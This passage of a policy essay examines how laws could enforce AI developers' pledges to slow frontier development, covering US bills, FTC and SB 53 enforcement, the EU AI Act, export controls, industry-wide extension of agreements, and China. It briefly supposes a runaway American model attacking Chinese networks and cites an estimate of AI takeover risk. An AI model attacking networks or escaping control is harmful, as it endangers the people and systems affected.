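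| Main rule | Models must meet government safety standards | Each advanced model needs approval before release | No binding federal safety standards |
| Limit on pace | The regulator can set one | None | None |

The SAFE AI Act is the only one of the three bills that could directly enforce a pledge on the pace of AI development. It would let the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the Commerce Department's testing centre, require companies to keep to "bounds on the rate of growth in capabilities" or to limits on the inputs to development. It is also the only one with sponsors from both parties, though Maloy is its only Republican sponsor.

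AI Futures Project proposes one possible limit on inputs. Companies would have to use at least 70% of their computing power to serve outside customers and 25% for safety research, leaving 5% for improving their models. To avoid arguments over what counts as safety research, they would have to publish nearly all the code and results from that research. A company could still use the 25% to make its models more capable, but it would be sharing its discoveries with competitors. The rule would also prevent a repeat of what happened at OpenAI in August, when most of the computing power taken from one model went into training others.

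The bill's main weakness is its timetable. The commerce secretary could issue emergency orders to halt a model almost immediately, but Hashim and colleagues report that most other measures would take effect only after 18 months. In Gan's model, a full-speed race could be over by then. A private pledge that expired when those measures took effect could cover the gap.

### What existing laws can do

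**Deceptive promises.** The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against deceptive business practices under existing law. It has to show that a company said or did something likely to mislead reasonable consumers and affect their choices. In 2012 Facebook accepted an FTC order over broken privacy promises, and in 2019 it agreed to pay $5 billion for violating that order.

A company that publicly promised to stop training and secretly carried on could face a similar case. It would probably argue that the lie was not material, since its customers lost nothing and might have got a better model. The FTC presumes that explicit claims are material, but a company can dispute this. A first offence also usually leads to an order rather than a fine. Facebook's penalty came seven years after its order, which would be a very long delay in AI.

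The law on deception could even discourage clear pledges, because a company that wanted to avoid the FTC would state an opinion instead of making a specific promise. The FTC could hardly prove that an opinion such as "We need to pace the frontier" is false, but investigators can check whether a company kept a promise such as "We will not train a larger model before 1 April."

The FTC was already investigating two frontier developers in 2026. CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (2026) reports that the agency sought documents on incidents, safeguards and privacy policies. It later demanded testimony from Anthropic's executives. No charges appear to have followed by early December, but the FTC could compel evidence that METR could only request. FTC chair Ferguson is also a vice chair of the White House task force that agreed on the accord's deadlines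 with the companies. He would be well placed to notice if a company falsely claimed to have met them, but he might not want to expose the failure of an arrangement he had helped to run.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires the largest frontier developers to publish a safety framework and comply with it. It also bans materially false statements about their compliance. If Anthropic and OpenAI wrote a pledge into their frameworks, California's attorney general could penalise a breach.

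The maximum fine under SB 53 is $1 million per violation, however, while cheating might be worth $3.5 billion to Anthropic on the lowest of the earlier estimates. A company can also change its framework if it publishes the new version and its reasons for the change. The law defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, and Anthropic used less than that for most of the models it released in 2026. SB 53 would be most useful for protecting whistleblowers, who could expose a breach that other penalties would then punish.

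**The EU AI Act.** The European Union's threshold is ten times lower. The act presumes that models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations pose systemic risk, and their developers must assess and reduce that risk and report serious incidents. Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to fine them up to 3% of their previous year's worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission can also order a company to restrict or withdraw a model.

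The previous year's revenue is a weak basis for fining a company growing as fast as Anthropic. Three percent of its run rate would be about $2 billion in late 2026 but only $270 million at the end of 2025. The law also applies mainly to models on the European market, so a company could probably break a pledge with a model it used only for its own research in California.

**Export controls** let the US government require a licence before a company sends certain goods or technology abroad. On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department used them to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on 1 July. OpenAI limited the first release of its GPT-5.6 model at the government's request. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) calls the result a licensing system in practice, although an executive order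 that month had disclaimed any licensing requirement.

The episode shows that the government can hold back a finished model within days and without new legislation. But withdrawing a model from customers does not stop its developer from using it to build the next one. The order also restrained one company while its rivals carried on, which is the situation a mutual pledge is meant to avoid. In early November the administration was still refusing to release information about its arrangements for testing models, so companies could not predict what would lead to the next order.

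### A law that starts when enough companies sign

None of these powers can make a company join a pledge. Labour law in several European countries offers a model for compelling companies to join. In the Netherlands, a union and a group of employers can negotiate pay and conditions for their own workers. If the agreement covers a large enough majority of the industry's workers, usually at least 55–60%, the labour minister can extend it to every employer in the industry, including those that would have undercut it by staying out. Swiss law normally requires the agreement to cover more than half of the employers and more than half of the workers, so neither a few large firms nor many small ones can meet both thresholds alone.

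A law for AI companies could work the same way. Suppose that once any two of the three companies in the earlier example sign, the restraint binds all three, and the penalties are high enough for everyone to comply. These are company A's payoffs:

| How many of the other two sign | A signs | A refuses |
|---|---|---|
| Both | 6 | 6 |
| One | 6 | 3 |
| Neither | 3 | 3 |

Company A never does worse by signing, and no company can get the payoff of 9 that an outsider would earn by racing alone. Unlike a private pledge, the law can therefore take effect once two companies sign, without leaving the third free to race.

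The law would also give companies with a majority of the computing power control over the rest. In the earlier example, five companies have 40%, 25%, 20%, 10% and 5% of the computing power. If the threshold were 55%, the two largest could impose terms that suited them on the three smaller ones. Or the second, third and fourth largest could impose a freeze on the leader just to catch up.

In 2007 a German employers' association dominated by Deutsche Post, the former postal monopoly, agreed on a high minimum wage for letter carriers, and the government extended it to competing firms from January 2008. Deutsche Post already paid well, so the extension mainly hurt its lower-paying rivals. Many companies in the PIN group, one of the largest rivals, soon filed for insolvency. A federal court struck down the extension in 2010 because the ministry had not properly consulted the other employers.

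An American version would also have to avoid a constitutional problem. A 1935 law let companies producing more than two-thirds of the country's coal agree with miners' representatives on maximum working hours for the entire industry. The Supreme Court struck it down the following year in *Carter v. Carter Coal*, objecting that it gave private companies power over unwilling competitors. But in 1939 the Court upheld a law that made tobacco inspections compulsory at a market only if two-thirds of the growers voting approved. Congress had written the tobacco rules, and the growers decided only whether they took effect. Congress should therefore write the AI restraint itself and use the companies' signatures only to bring it into effect. This would also make it harder for the largest companies to choose terms that hurt the others.

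### Capture, delay and a government that prefers speed

In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) accepts that commercial competition makes AI more dangerous but asks whether the industry should police itself, given that Amodei's company, Anthropic, was winning the race. A leading company can sincerely fear a disaster and still prefer rules that preserve its lead. An expensive licensing process, for example, would burden a small developer much more than Anthropic. Lawmakers could reduce this problem by applying the rules only near the frontier and paying evaluators from a common fund instead of letting each company pay its own.

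A government can also misuse its powers. Amodei's June essay, *Policy on the AI Exponential*, proposes a power to block models, with protections against political favouritism and arbitrary decisions. AI Futures Project argues that some limits are easier to abuse than others. A limit on computing power applies to every company in the same way, whereas a limit on estimated risk depends on someone's judgement, which officials could use to punish a company they disliked. The computing limit is more precise, so it may be worth having even if it tracks the danger less closely.

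Congress may be too slow. Amodei's June essay compares lawmakers to Treebeard, the tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who takes a whole day to say hello. A law could allow for this by letting a regulator set numerical limits later, as the SAFE AI Act does. But the regulator could also decide not to set any.

A government that prefers speed is the more serious problem. Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) reported in September that Trump remained opposed to regulation and that consensus in Congress was hard to reach. The Democrats' midterm victory makes a bill more likely to pass, but the president can veto it, and overriding a veto takes two-thirds of both chambers. Even if a law passed, an unwilling administration could set lax limits or fail to inspect anyone. The companies might then cite their compliance with the weak law as a reason not to sign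 a stricter pledge.

A pledge should therefore not depend on a single government agency. Signatories could keep their own bonds and evaluators after a law takes effect, and the law could let state attorneys general and the pledge's custodian sue over breaches. Earlier proposals might have prevented suits by state attorneys general. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) describes a June draft that would have overridden state laws for three years, but none of the three December bills overrides stronger state laws.

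### When the rivals are in China

An American law can keep a Chinese developer's products out of the American market, but it can't stop that developer from training a model in China. AI Futures Project still thinks a domestic limit is worth having. In one illustration, American regulation lowers the chance of an irreversible AI takeover from 75% to around 40% while keeping the United States ahead of China. The figures are assumptions, but they suggest how much danger a purely national law might leave.

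The United States can also slow China by restricting its access to chips, and Amodei supports three bills that would tighten those controls. The controls are hard to enforce. According to Hashim and colleagues, members of Congress questioned Huang in early December about Nvidia chips allegedly diverted to China through a company called Megaspeed, and Huang said he had not known about it.

The American and Chinese governments took a small step toward cooperation in September 2026. Around the time of a Chinese state visit to Washington, the White House announced steps to set up a hotline for reporting AI incidents and to encourage further cooperation. Amodei welcomed these steps. A hotline could help if, for example, a runaway American model attacked Chinese networks and Beijing had to decide quickly whether the attack was deliberate. But it would not limit anyone's AI training or let either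 country inspect the other.

A national limit could be conditional. AI Futures Project suggests that the United States tighten its limit if China adopts similar rules and relax it if China speeds up. This would be a mutual conditional pledge between governments, and it would need the same parts as one between companies, including a way to verify compliance. A relaxation clause would also let Chinese developers weaken American restraint by racing. The law could make this less tempting by requiring officials to have evidence that Chinese models had narrowed the gap by a stated amount, not just a report that China was speeding up, before they relaxed the limit.
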